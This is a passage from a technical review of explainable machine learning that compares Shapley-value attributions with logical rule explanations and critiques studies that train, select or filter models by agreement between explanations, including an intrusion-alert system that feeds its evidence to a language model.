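| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

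Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives

$$\phi_3=\frac{0.125}{4}+\frac{0.125+0.125+0.125+0.25}{12}\approx 0.083.$$

The same sixteen averages give the other three values. For feature 4, the changes in the average cancel. Fixing it raises the average by 0.125 if only feature 1 is already fixed and lowers it by 0.125 if only feature 2 is. If feature 3 is also fixed, the changes are +0.25 and −0.25. In the other four cases, fixing feature 4 doesn't change the average.

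| Feature | Shapley value | Rank by size | Minimal rules that contain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.125 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | −0.333 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | +0.083 | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 of 2 |

Feature 3 is irrelevant but outranks feature 4, which is relevant. The top two features are 2 and 1, so the first rule has a feature agreement of 1 and the second has 0.5, even though both rules are equally correct.

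The zeros in the first table show where rules and attributions disagree. Once the fixed features are sufficient, the output can't change, so fixing another feature adds nothing to that feature's Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that all of the credit therefore comes from sets that are not yet sufficient. Feature 3 gets credit because fixing it changes the average output when the other fixed features are not sufficient, but fixing it never makes them sufficient.

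The contrastive explanations are feature 2 alone and features 1 and 4 together, so neither includes feature 3. A reader might still expect feature 3 to be useful for changing the result, because the prediction is 0 and feature 3's positive sign means that it pushes towards 1.

### Larger functions and numerical outputs

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from three upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value. They also prove that a relevant feature can have a value of 0 for any odd number of features from three upwards. For any even number from four upwards, both conflicts can occur in the same prediction, as in $\kappa_{I4}$. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest value.

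The proofs build large examples from smaller functions. The construction for a relevant feature with a value of 0 starts with almost any function, adds a copy that uses new features, and adds one more feature that switches between the two. The input is chosen so that both functions have identical feature values. Flipping the switch makes no difference on average, because the functions are the same apart from the names of their features. But the switch can still be part of a minimal rule, since fixing it removes the need to fix the features of the function that is switched off.

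The worst case for measuring agreement is when an irrelevant feature ranks first. In the four-feature version, the function outputs 1 if *x*₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1,1,1,1) it outputs 0, and the only minimal rule is "if *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are all 1, then 0". The Shapley values are about −0.12 for each of those three features and +0.17 for feature 4, so the top three must include feature 4 and leave out one of the features in the rule.

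The only correct minimal rule therefore has a feature agreement of 2/3. This is the lowest possible score when both sets contain three of the four features, and is below the chance level of 3/4. A rule that used feature 4 and whichever two features the software ranked next would score 1, but it would cover two inputs and be wrong on one of them.

The conflict also occurs in models that predict numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two binary features that outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ is 1. If *x*₁ is 0, it outputs −½ when *x*₂ is 0 and 1½ when *x*₂ is 1. At (1,1), *x*₁ alone guarantees the prediction. Its Shapley value is

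$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(1-0.75)+(1-1.25)\right]=0,$$

because learning that *x*₁ is 1 raises the expected output by a quarter if *x*₂ is unknown and lowers it by a quarter if *x*₂ is known. The irrelevant feature *x*₂ gets 0.25, which is all the credit there is. The exact rule "if *x*₁ = 1, then 1" has no overlap with the top feature.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism beyond Boolean functions by showing that the conflict can also occur in models with a Lipschitz guarantee, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

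### How often it happens

A proof that examples exist doesn't show that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds on the number of affected functions, but the bounds are very loose. With ten features, the bound for the double fault in $\kappa_{I4}$ is 65,534 functions out of $2^{1024}$. With four features, the bound is 2, but a complete search found 2,592 such functions.

That search, from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, covered all 65,536 functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The second figure is high partly because each function was tested at 16 inputs. Across all 1,048,576 pairs of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one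 in 105,184, or about 10%.

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six small benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features and checked every possible input. The last column of the table covers the top two features for the datasets with six features and the top three for the others.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Inputs where this puts an irrelevant feature in the top two or three |
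| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corral | 6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3% | 0% |

For three of the models, the misplaced features were always too far down the ranking to affect a top-*k* measure. For the others, the effect on agreement could be large. In one xd6 prediction, two of the three highest-ranked features were irrelevant, so no minimal rule could share more than one feature with the top three. These percentages count every combination of feature values equally, so they could be higher or lower on real data, where some combinations are much more common than others.

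These were exact Shapley values. When Huang and Marques-Silva ran the SHAP software on the same models, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of 3,200 predictions. In more than 70% of predictions, at least five pairs of features were in the wrong order. An agreement score based on SHAP's estimates can therefore be low because the estimates are inaccurate, because the rule and the attribution answer different questions, or both.

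### Were Shapley values meant to measure sufficiency?

One defence of SHAP is that it is meant to divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, not to find a sufficient set. It does this correctly for $\kappa_{I4}$, where the four values add up to −0.375, the output of 0 minus the average of 0.375. Feature 3 changes the average, so it receives part of the difference. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a similar objection to earlier criticisms of such explainers, namely that some explainers are meant to rank features rather than select a sufficient set.

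They answer that people who promote Shapley values do claim something close to this. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley explanations for individual predictions in 2010 and wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. If an irrelevant feature has no influence, a nonzero score contradicts that claim.

The argument depends on the meaning of "influence". In the mathematics of Shapley values, a feature has no influence if adding it never changes the value of any set. Feature 3 changes the average for five of the eight sets in the table above, so it has influence in this sense, and the formula is consistent with its own definition. Huang and Marques-Silva mean that a feature has no influence if fixing it never helps to guarantee the prediction. Their examples show that a SHAP ranking is not a list of what was needed for a decision, though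 many people probably read it that way. They don't show that the values are wrong as average effects.

Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the dispute is about interpretation. NeurIPS, the conference that published SHAP, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

Both rules and attributions can fail to be faithful if faithfulness means reporting what the model relied on. At (0,0,1,1), a program that follows the definition of $\kappa_{I4}$ line by line would read *x*₃, then *x*₄, and then return *x*₂. It would read feature 3, which is in no minimal rule, but not feature 1, which is in one of the rules and has the second-largest Shapley value. Another program that computes the same function could check *x*₁ and *x*₂ first and return 0 if both are 0, without reading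 features 3 and 4. Both kinds of explanation depend only on inputs and outputs, so they would be the same for the two programs.

In practice, the choice may depend on what people need from an explanation. Abductive and contrastive explanations are more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. A lender who wants to know which features move its risk scores most across many applicants has more use for the averages.

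### Changing what the Shapley formula measures

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, take a more conciliatory position. They argue that the Shapley formula is fine and that the trouble comes entirely from what SHAP puts into it, the average output *v(S)*. One remedy is to replace the average with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

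A feature's score is then the share of all orders of adding features in which adding that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. This is the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power from 1954, with sufficient sets in place of winning coalitions.

For $\kappa_{I4}$ at (0,0,1,1), the new scores are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. Only the irrelevant feature gets 0. Features 1 and 4 now tie for second place, so each of the two minimal rules has a feature agreement of 0.75, averaged over both ways of breaking the tie. In the two-feature model with numerical outputs, *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0.

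For some models, ordinary Shapley values already do this. If the invented lender's yes-or-no decision is measured against the risk-free applicant, missed payments, debts and income get equal Shapley values, just as they tied under the lender's rules, and these values are exactly the new scores. They match because the reference values are the most favourable ones possible, so any set of features that leads to a denial alongside them would lead to a denial alongside any other values. Ordinary Shapley values can differ from the new scores if a feature raises the output in some circumstances and lowers it in others, as *x*₄ does in $\kappa_{I4}$ when it switches the output between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

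*The Explanation Game* (2025) also replaces the average, and says that doing so reveals a fundamental relationship between selecting features and scoring them. By 2026, Létoffé and colleagues were calling the usual SHAP scores flawed and the new ones "corrected".

The correction can take a lot of computing. A score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones identifies the relevant features, so computing it can't be easier than deciding relevance. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, which rules out a fast general method unless P = NP. For one family of Boolean circuits, ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time to compute, but deciding relevance is NP-complete. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a small change to the SHAP software that barely affects its speed but fixes only some of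 the problems.

Agreement between the new attributions and the rules is also weaker evidence, because both come from the same sufficiency tests. A match is therefore partly built in, and an error in those tests would affect both.

### Scoring features by the rules that contain them

A more direct way to turn rules into scores is to list every abductive explanation for a prediction and count how often each feature appears. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, call the result formal feature attribution. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all abductive explanations for the prediction, the score of feature *i* is

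$$\text{ffa}(i)=\frac{|\{S\in\mathbb{A}: i\in S\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

For $\kappa_{I4}$ the scores are 1/2, 1, 0 and 1/2. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts that a salesman with a bachelor's degree earns less than 50,000 dollars. His education and working hours are enough to guarantee the prediction, and so are his education and marital status. Education is in both sets, so it scores 1, while hours and marital status are in one set each and score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both assigned some importance to his family relationship, which is irrelevant, and neither ranked education as the most important feature.

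Plain counting ignores the length of the rules. A feature that is enough by itself gets no more credit than one that needs nine others. A weighted version fixes this by dividing each rule's credit equally among its features. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) independently derives both versions from two indices of voting power and adds a third measure, the responsibility index, which gives a feature 1 divided by the length of the shortest rule that contains it. The paper proves that each of the three is the only measure that satisfies a particular list of conditions, and every list includes a score of 0 for irrelevant features.

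Their example is a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 dollars in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. The last row of the table applies the Shapley formula to sufficiency, as in the previous section.

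| Measure | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted version | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley formula with sufficiency | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

In the last three rows, the top two features are credit score and bank balance. The rule about age and purpose is exact and minimal, but it contains neither of them, so its feature agreement is 0. Redefining the scores doesn't fully remove the conflict, because the scores summarise all the minimal rules for a prediction but an explainer returns only one of them.

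Yu and colleagues measured how far LIME and SHAP were from formal feature attribution for gradient-boosted models on 11 tabular datasets. For each test case, they ranked features by the absolute values of their LIME and SHAP scores and compared these rankings with the formal ones. The average Kendall's tau for a dataset ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. Across the 11 datasets, tau averaged 0.00 for LIME and 0.02 for SHAP, about what random rankings would give.

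The result was similar for two logistic regression models that predict which software changes will introduce bugs, with tau between −0.13 and 0.05 for both methods. Logistic regression simply adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, so model complexity can't fully explain the disagreement.

SHAP did better on small images. Its tau was between 0.24 and 0.48 on two handwritten-digit tasks and one chest X-ray task, all with images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, while LIME's was between −0.33 and −0.02. On the tabular datasets, rank-biased overlap was between 0.39 and 0.68 for the two methods. These values look better than the tau results partly because short lists of the same features overlap a lot by chance.

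Yu and colleagues call these distances errors, which assumes that formal feature attribution is the right answer. They acknowledge this, concluding that good approximations are worth developing "if we agree" that it is the right answer. Someone who wants average effects could equally say that formal feature attribution is wrong. Ties may also have lowered tau, because formal feature attribution gives every irrelevant feature for a prediction a score of 0, while LIME and SHAP can rank them.

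Formal feature attribution requires a description of the model in formal logic, and the number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Yu and colleagues therefore stop the search early and use the explanations found so far. On the 10 by 10 images, the ranking after ten seconds of searching was closer to the exact ranking than those from LIME or SHAP. The rules can also be longer than necessary in practice, because their guarantee has to hold even for combinations of feature values that never occur.

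### Anchors and LIME on the same text

The experiments so far relied on exact rules, which few people compute. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared two widely used explainers, Anchors and LIME, in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*. They began with classifiers simple enough for anyone to see which words mattered.

One classifier labels a review positive if it contains both *w*₁ and *w*₂, or if it contains *w*₃. For a review with all three words, Anchors returns only *w*₃. LIME returns all three, with equal weights for *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a higher weight for *w*₃. These weights are consistent with the theory in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021).

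Both explanations are correct. The anchor contains only *w*₃ because that word is enough by itself and Anchors looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough. Deleting *w*₃ wouldn't change the prediction, because *w*₁ and *w*₂ would still be there, but someone who saw only the anchor might think it would. LIME's weights show that the other two words matter but not that they work only as a pair. The agreement between the two explanations is 1 if *k* is the length of the anchor, because *w*₃ is also LIME's top word, but 1/3 if *k* is 3.

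Another of their examples looks similar but has a different cause. A classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor contains both words when "very" appears four times but loses "very" when it appears five times, even though the classifier only checks whether the word is present.

The change occurs because Anchors tests a candidate rule by deleting each occurrence of a word independently, with a probability of one half. The rule "good" fails only if every "very" is deleted, which happens 1 time in 16 with four occurrences and 1 time in 32 with five. Its precision therefore rises from 93.75% to 96.9%, passing the usual threshold of 95%. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition does not affect its attributions. The explainers disagree here because the shorter anchor does not guarantee the prediction, and an exact rule would still include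 "very".

Lopardo and Garreau then used logistic models, where each word's contribution to the prediction is known. It is the word's coefficient multiplied by its weight in the review. For each positive prediction, they computed the Jaccard index between the anchor and an equally long list of the model's most important words. They did the same with LIME's top words.

| Explainer | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
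| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME is better at finding the most important words, which is a fair reading of the table. But the task suits LIME, because LIME fits a linear model and the right answers here are the terms of a linear sum. They also note that an anchor is a minimal sufficient set and need not consist of the most important words.

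Suppose a review counts as positive if its words' contributions add up to more than 1, and three words contribute 3, 2 and 2 while the rest contribute nothing. Any one of the three is enough to make the review positive, so there are three equally short and correct anchors. The two anchors that use a word contributing 2 would score 0 in this test.

The scores also varied widely between reviews. On Yelp, the standard deviation for Anchors was 0.43 around a mean of 0.29, close to the 0.45 we would get if every score were either 0 or 1. Many of the anchors must therefore have missed the most important words entirely. Some of those may have been bad rules, and others may have been good rules based on less important words. We can't tell which from the overlap alone, but we could by measuring each anchor's precision on new variants of the review.

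## What happens when agreement is used as a target or a filter

Most of the studies so far produced rules and attributions separately and then measured how well they matched. But rule learners and training procedures can also optimize for agreement, and monitoring systems can use it to decide which predictions to trust. A high score is then harder to interpret, because it may show only that the procedure worked as designed.

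### Rules built from the ranking that grades them

Kozielski and colleagues built guided rules from a ranking of the model's features, and these rules matched the ranking much better than ordinary rules did. They would probably have done so with any ranking, because the program tries the top-ranked features first even if the order is random. The match shows that the construction worked, but it is no evidence that the ranking is right.

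Suppose a ranking for the invented lender wrongly puts overdraft fees first, followed by debts and income, even though the model does not use overdraft fees. Because these fees coincide with repeated missed payments in the lender's records, the program guided by this ranking could produce the rule "overdraft fees, debts above 40% of income, income below 30,000 dollars: deny". This rule agrees perfectly with the ranking and has a fidelity of 97.5%, the same as the correct rule.

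To catch the mistake, an analyst needs a check that doesn't reuse the ranking. The analyst could try a different attribution method, such as marginal Shapley values, although a second method can share the first one's errors. The analyst could also change the answer about fees, hold everything else fixed, and see that the model's output stays the same. The most conclusive check is to compare the rule with the lender's table of risk points, but such ground truth is usually available only when researchers have built or altered the model themselves.

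The ranking doesn't guarantee fidelity, so fidelity is not circular in the way agreement is. An analyst can grow one set of rules from the real ranking and another from a shuffled one. If both sets match the model's predictions equally well, the real ranking has not improved fidelity.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tested SHAP-guided rules against known truth. The method, RuleSHAP, is a version of RuleFit that uses SHAP scores twice. Features with high scores are more likely to enter the decision trees that generate candidate rules, and the regression that selects the final rules penalises rules that use low-scoring features.

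For the test, Sovrano planted rules in five language models. Each model first rated thousands of topics on properties such as how common or how positive they were. A program then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition, for example telling the model to answer in one sentence if the topic was not very common. The rule extractors had to recover these conditions from the ratings and from measurements of the answers, such as length. There were 14 pairs of a condition and a measurement it affected, or 70 cases across the five models.

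RuleSHAP's top rule matched the planted condition exactly in 40 of the 70 cases, compared with 22 for ordinary RuleFit. A version of RuleSHAP that gave every feature equal weight matched only 13, so the SHAP scores helped. RuleSHAP did worst on conditions that no single range could describe, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5, where it matched 12 of 30.

The SHAP ranking that guided the rules was often wrong. In 15 of the cases, the condition depended on one feature, and SHAP ranked that feature first in only six. RuleSHAP recovered the exact condition in ten of those 15, so in at least four cases the rule was right even though the top SHAP feature was wrong. A check for agreement with the top feature would have counted against those rules.

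Fidelity scores would not have shown RuleSHAP's advantage either. Sovrano also measured how well each method's top rules predicted which topics met the planted condition, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

It is also possible to change the model instead of the rules. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks so that two attribution methods would agree about them. Their experiments did not involve rules, but they show what can happen when agreement becomes a training objective. The networks minimised

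$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr].$$

$\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two methods' attribution scores for a case. Spearman's correlation *s* compares the rankings, and Pearson's correlation *p* compares the scores themselves. λ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ divides the weight between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign where the formula above has a second minus sign. This is presumably a mistake, because a network trained to minimise the printed version would learn to make its explanations disagree.

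Training requires differentiable explanations, which rules out standard LIME and SHAP. Schwarzschild and colleagues used two methods based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each feature changes. One takes the gradient at the case being explained. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the case.

They trained networks on three datasets (Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity) with six or seven features each. On California Housing, the two methods originally put 87% of feature pairs in the same order on test cases, and training with λ = 0.5 raised this to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

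The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression, of an ordinary network and of a network trained for agreement with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues considered a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beat logistic regression, since otherwise people might as well use the simpler model. All three networks in the last column do beat it, but on California Housing the training removed about half of the network's advantage. With λ = 0.5 and the Pearson term alone, the California network's accuracy fell to 80.3%, below that of logistic regression.

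### Better explanations or only more similar ones

Agreement can rise because explanations have become useless. If every explainer listed the features in alphabetical order, agreement would be perfect. Schwarzschild and colleagues had no ground truth to test for this, so they added as many random features as there were real ones and counted how often an explanation's top five included at least one random feature. With random rankings, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

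| Dataset | LIME, ordinary network | LIME, trained for agreement | SHAP, ordinary network | SHAP, trained for agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 30.4% | 25.1% | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| California Housing | 22.6% | 21.2% | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Electricity | 11.8% | 9.1% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

They concluded that the training had not corrupted the explanations. This seems right for Bank Marketing and Electricity, where none of the six explainers they tested got worse. But on California Housing, the dataset they also used to illustrate the gain in agreement, five of the six got worse. Most of the changes were small, but SHAP's rate more than doubled.

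Even a good result on this test is limited evidence. An explanation that swapped the most and least important real features would pass if the random ones stayed at the bottom. The training also changes the network, which may have learned to rely less on the random features. That would improve the model, but it wouldn't show that the explanations had become more accurate.

Linearity alone doesn't explain the higher agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that training for agreement made the networks more nearly linear. This could raise agreement because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a case equals the average gradient along any path to it. But when they used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make other networks similarly linear, agreement hardly improved.

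They suggest that agreement has a practical benefit, because the choice of explainer matters less when the explainers agree, but they don't claim that it makes a model more interpretable. They point out that nobody has tested whether people make better judgements about models trained this way. After such training, agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the explainers no longer reach the same answer independently.

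### Later attempts to train or select for explanations

Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, trained gradient-boosted trees with two penalties on their SHAP scores. One penalised entropy, which is high when importance is spread over many features, and the other penalised differences in scores between cases. Average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65 on five classification datasets and from 1.17 to 1.12 on five regression datasets. Accuracy improved slightly. The paper presents the lower entropy as better interpretability, but the training penalised entropy directly, and the paper has no separate test of whether the explanations became more faithful or more useful.

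The second penalty could do harm. Saadallah describes it as encouraging similar cases to have similar explanations, but the formula gives every pair of cases equal weight, however different they are. It would therefore also penalise a lender's model for denying one applicant over missed payments and another over a short credit history.

*EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the accuracy target unchanged and searches a set of almost equally accurate models for the one whose attribution ranking best matches the ranking a particular user wants. This can be a reasonable way to choose a model. If two models are equally accurate, a lender may prefer the one that relies more on missed payments. But the search can also favour a model whose attributions are wrong but happen to match the user's ranking, and the more models it considers, the more chances it has to find one.

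Li and colleagues report gains of up to 0.43 in faithfulness and 0.51 in plausibility, both measured as rank correlations. They cannot measure faithfulness for a neural network because they have no true ranking to compare with. For logistic regression, they take the true ranking from the model's coefficients. In one of the logistic regression experiments, the user's preferred ranking is the true ranking, so faithfulness and plausibility are the same number.

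Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel reported a more informative experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square that went with the correct answer in up to 95% of training images. They trained image classifiers to produce explanations that matched a target, the outline of the clothing, and then tested the classifiers' behaviour separately.

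Two of the training methods penalised attributions that didn't match this outline. They increased the average share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points when the cues were no longer correlated with the answer. A third method trained the network on images that showed only the clothing, without constraining its explanations. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the explanations less.

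The researchers also ran the evaluation with explainers not used in training. Gains with other gradient methods were similar to those with the method used in training, but gains with LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image, were smaller and less consistent. An evaluation with only gradient methods would have overstated the training's success.

In one experiment with the coloured square, a combination of methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. The explanations also moved towards the clothing, but they became worse at predicting which changes to the image would affect the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had. They describe the general problem using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it directly.

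Their target was a human-drawn idea of what the model should use, so the experiment concerns plausibility rather than agreement between two explainers. But the method would also apply to rules. Someone who trains a model to agree with its surrogate rules could likewise change the inputs and check whether the model responds as the rules predict.

### Using agreement as a filter

A filter accepts or rejects explanations or predictions based on agreement, without changing the model. It is useful only if the ones it accepts are right more often than the ones it rejects.

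Some evidence suggests that agreement can carry this kind of information. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found, across many datasets, that when equally accurate models agreed more, their explanations tended to be closer to the process that generated the data. But the paper did not study agreement between rules and attributions, and it measured whether explanations were true to the data, not to a particular model.

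Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, used voting to combine the rankings of ten explainers of the same image classifier into a consensus. They then masked the parts of the image that the consensus ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still performed. A lower score means the classifier relied more on the masked parts. On one set of photographs, the consensus was no better than the best single explainer, which scored 0.34, while combinations of all ten scored 0.35 to 0.39.

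Xu and colleagues improved the combinations to between 0.30 and 0.32 by keeping only a few of the top explanations, chosen so that their differences from the consensus followed the pattern the voting methods assume. The best single explainer still scored better on a related measure based on how often masking changed the prediction.

*Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) describes ExCYDER, which filters security alerts by how well rules and SHAP scores agree. ExCYDER is the predecessor of CyTReX and monitors the same kind of energy network for attacks. A gradient-boosted model classifies the traffic. For each alert, the system compares the decision rules it extracts from the model with the alert's SHAP scores. It labels the alert "verified" if they agree by at least 50%, and otherwise marks it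 for further review by an analyst.

The agreement score has three parts. Overlap measures how many of the rule's features are among the top SHAP features, and direction measures whether the two explanations push the prediction in the same direction. Coverage is the share of total SHAP importance that belongs to the features both explanations share.

The detector was over 98% accurate. In a seven-minute simulation with 250 traffic samples, 121 of them malicious, agreement averaged 44.6%, and 54.5% of the alerts passed. If there was one alert for each malicious sample, 66 alerts passed and 55 failed.

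The paper doesn't report whether the failed alerts were wrong more often than those that passed, which is how a filter should be tested. If the detector was 98% accurate in this simulation, it made at most five mistakes in 250 samples, so at least 50 of the 55 failed alerts were correct. The filter could still be useful if nearly all of the mistakes were among the 55, since analysts would then know which alerts to check.

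But this simulation was too small to show it. If four of the 121 alerts were wrong, all four would be among the 55 failures about 4% of the time even if agreement had nothing to do with accuracy. A convincing test would need many more mistakes, either from a longer run or from a less accurate detector. It would also need to compare the filter with the detector's own confidence, which requires no extra computation and may identify the doubtful alerts just as well.

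Popoola and colleagues also report that the check changed the detector's confidence by no more than 5%, and they take this to confirm that it preserved the detector's reliability. A change this small shows only that the check had little effect.

### How CyTReX turns agreement into confidence

CyTReX gives agreement a larger role. After adjusting the classifier's confidence, it passes all the evidence to a language model, which writes a ranked list of possible attacks. If *S* is its agreement score and *Q* its score for the quality of the rules, both described earlier, the adjustment is

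$$\text{new confidence}=\text{old confidence}\times(0.5+0.5V),\qquad V=\max(S,\ 0.5\,Q).$$

Suppose the rules use four features, two of which are among the top four SHAP features, and the directions match. The paper defines overlap and coverage only in words, but on the natural reading each is 2/4. With weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 for overlap, direction and coverage, the agreement score is 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.225 = 0.55. A classifier confidence of 0.98 then becomes 0.98 × 0.775, or about 0.76.

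Even if overlap were a Jaccard index, which would be 2/6 here, both parts would depend only on how many features the two lists share. ExCYDER's version of coverage also depended on how important the shared features were. In the loan example, missed payments and debts carry 10 of the 13 points, while income and credit history carry only 3. ExCYDER's coverage would be much higher for a rule that shared the first pair with SHAP than for one that shared the second, but CyTReX would treat the two rules alike.

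The quality score makes the check even less sensitive. The table shows the result for four-feature rules of perfect quality, with an original confidence of 0.98 and matching directions for all shared features.

| Shared features | Agreement score | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 |

An analyst who saw a confidence of 0.74 could not tell whether the two explanations shared one feature or none, and sharing half the features would raise the confidence by only 0.02. Popoola and colleagues describe the weights as design choices and plan to study alternatives.

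The system was tested with different combinations of evidence on six types of attack that the classifier had learned to recognise. When given the alert and the classifier's interpretation, the language model kept the exact attack label in its top hypothesis for four of the six. Adding the rules and SHAP scores reduced this to two. The full system, which also looks up known attack techniques in public databases, kept the label in one.

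Popoola and colleagues explain the mismatches by comparing the full system with the version that had neither the explanations nor the database information. They think these additions lead the language model to give broader descriptions of an attack's effects instead of specific labels. For example, the full system described both kinds of restart attack as denial of service, which they count as a match in meaning. They accept some loss of exact labels in return for a richer interpretation.

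This account doesn't fit the version that added only the rules and SHAP scores. Its top hypothesis was "cold restart" for five of the six attacks, including one that disables a device's automatic messages and one that tells a device to stop an application. These answers are as specific as the correct labels, but most are wrong. The language model may have given too much weight to something in the added evidence, or the longer prompt may have made it less accurate.

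Six cases are too few to show whether adding the rules and SHAP scores hurts accuracy. Only two went from right to wrong, and none went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, both would be for the worse a quarter of the time. All of the results also come from one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger model might use the same evidence better.

Two further attacks, which the classifier had not seen in training, show a different limitation. In both, an intruder was gathering information about the network, but the full system's top hypothesis was a replay attack, in which someone resends old commands. Popoola and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which can only assign labels it was trained on, and conclude that the system needs a separate way to recognise unfamiliar attacks. An agreement check can't reliably catch such an error, because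 the rules and the SHAP scores both explain the classifier's output and could agree perfectly even when that output is wrong.

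## Testing explanations without human ground truth

Agreement is a useful measure of quality only if explanations that agree are correct more often than explanations that don't. To check this, researchers need cases where they know which explanation is correct. Human labels can't provide this, so researchers have developed several substitutes, each of which gives misleading results in some situations.

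### Why human labels do not settle the matter

For some tasks, nobody can label the part of the input that an explanation should highlight. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that predicts diabetes from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors don't yet know what in the signal indicates the disease, so they couldn't mark it.

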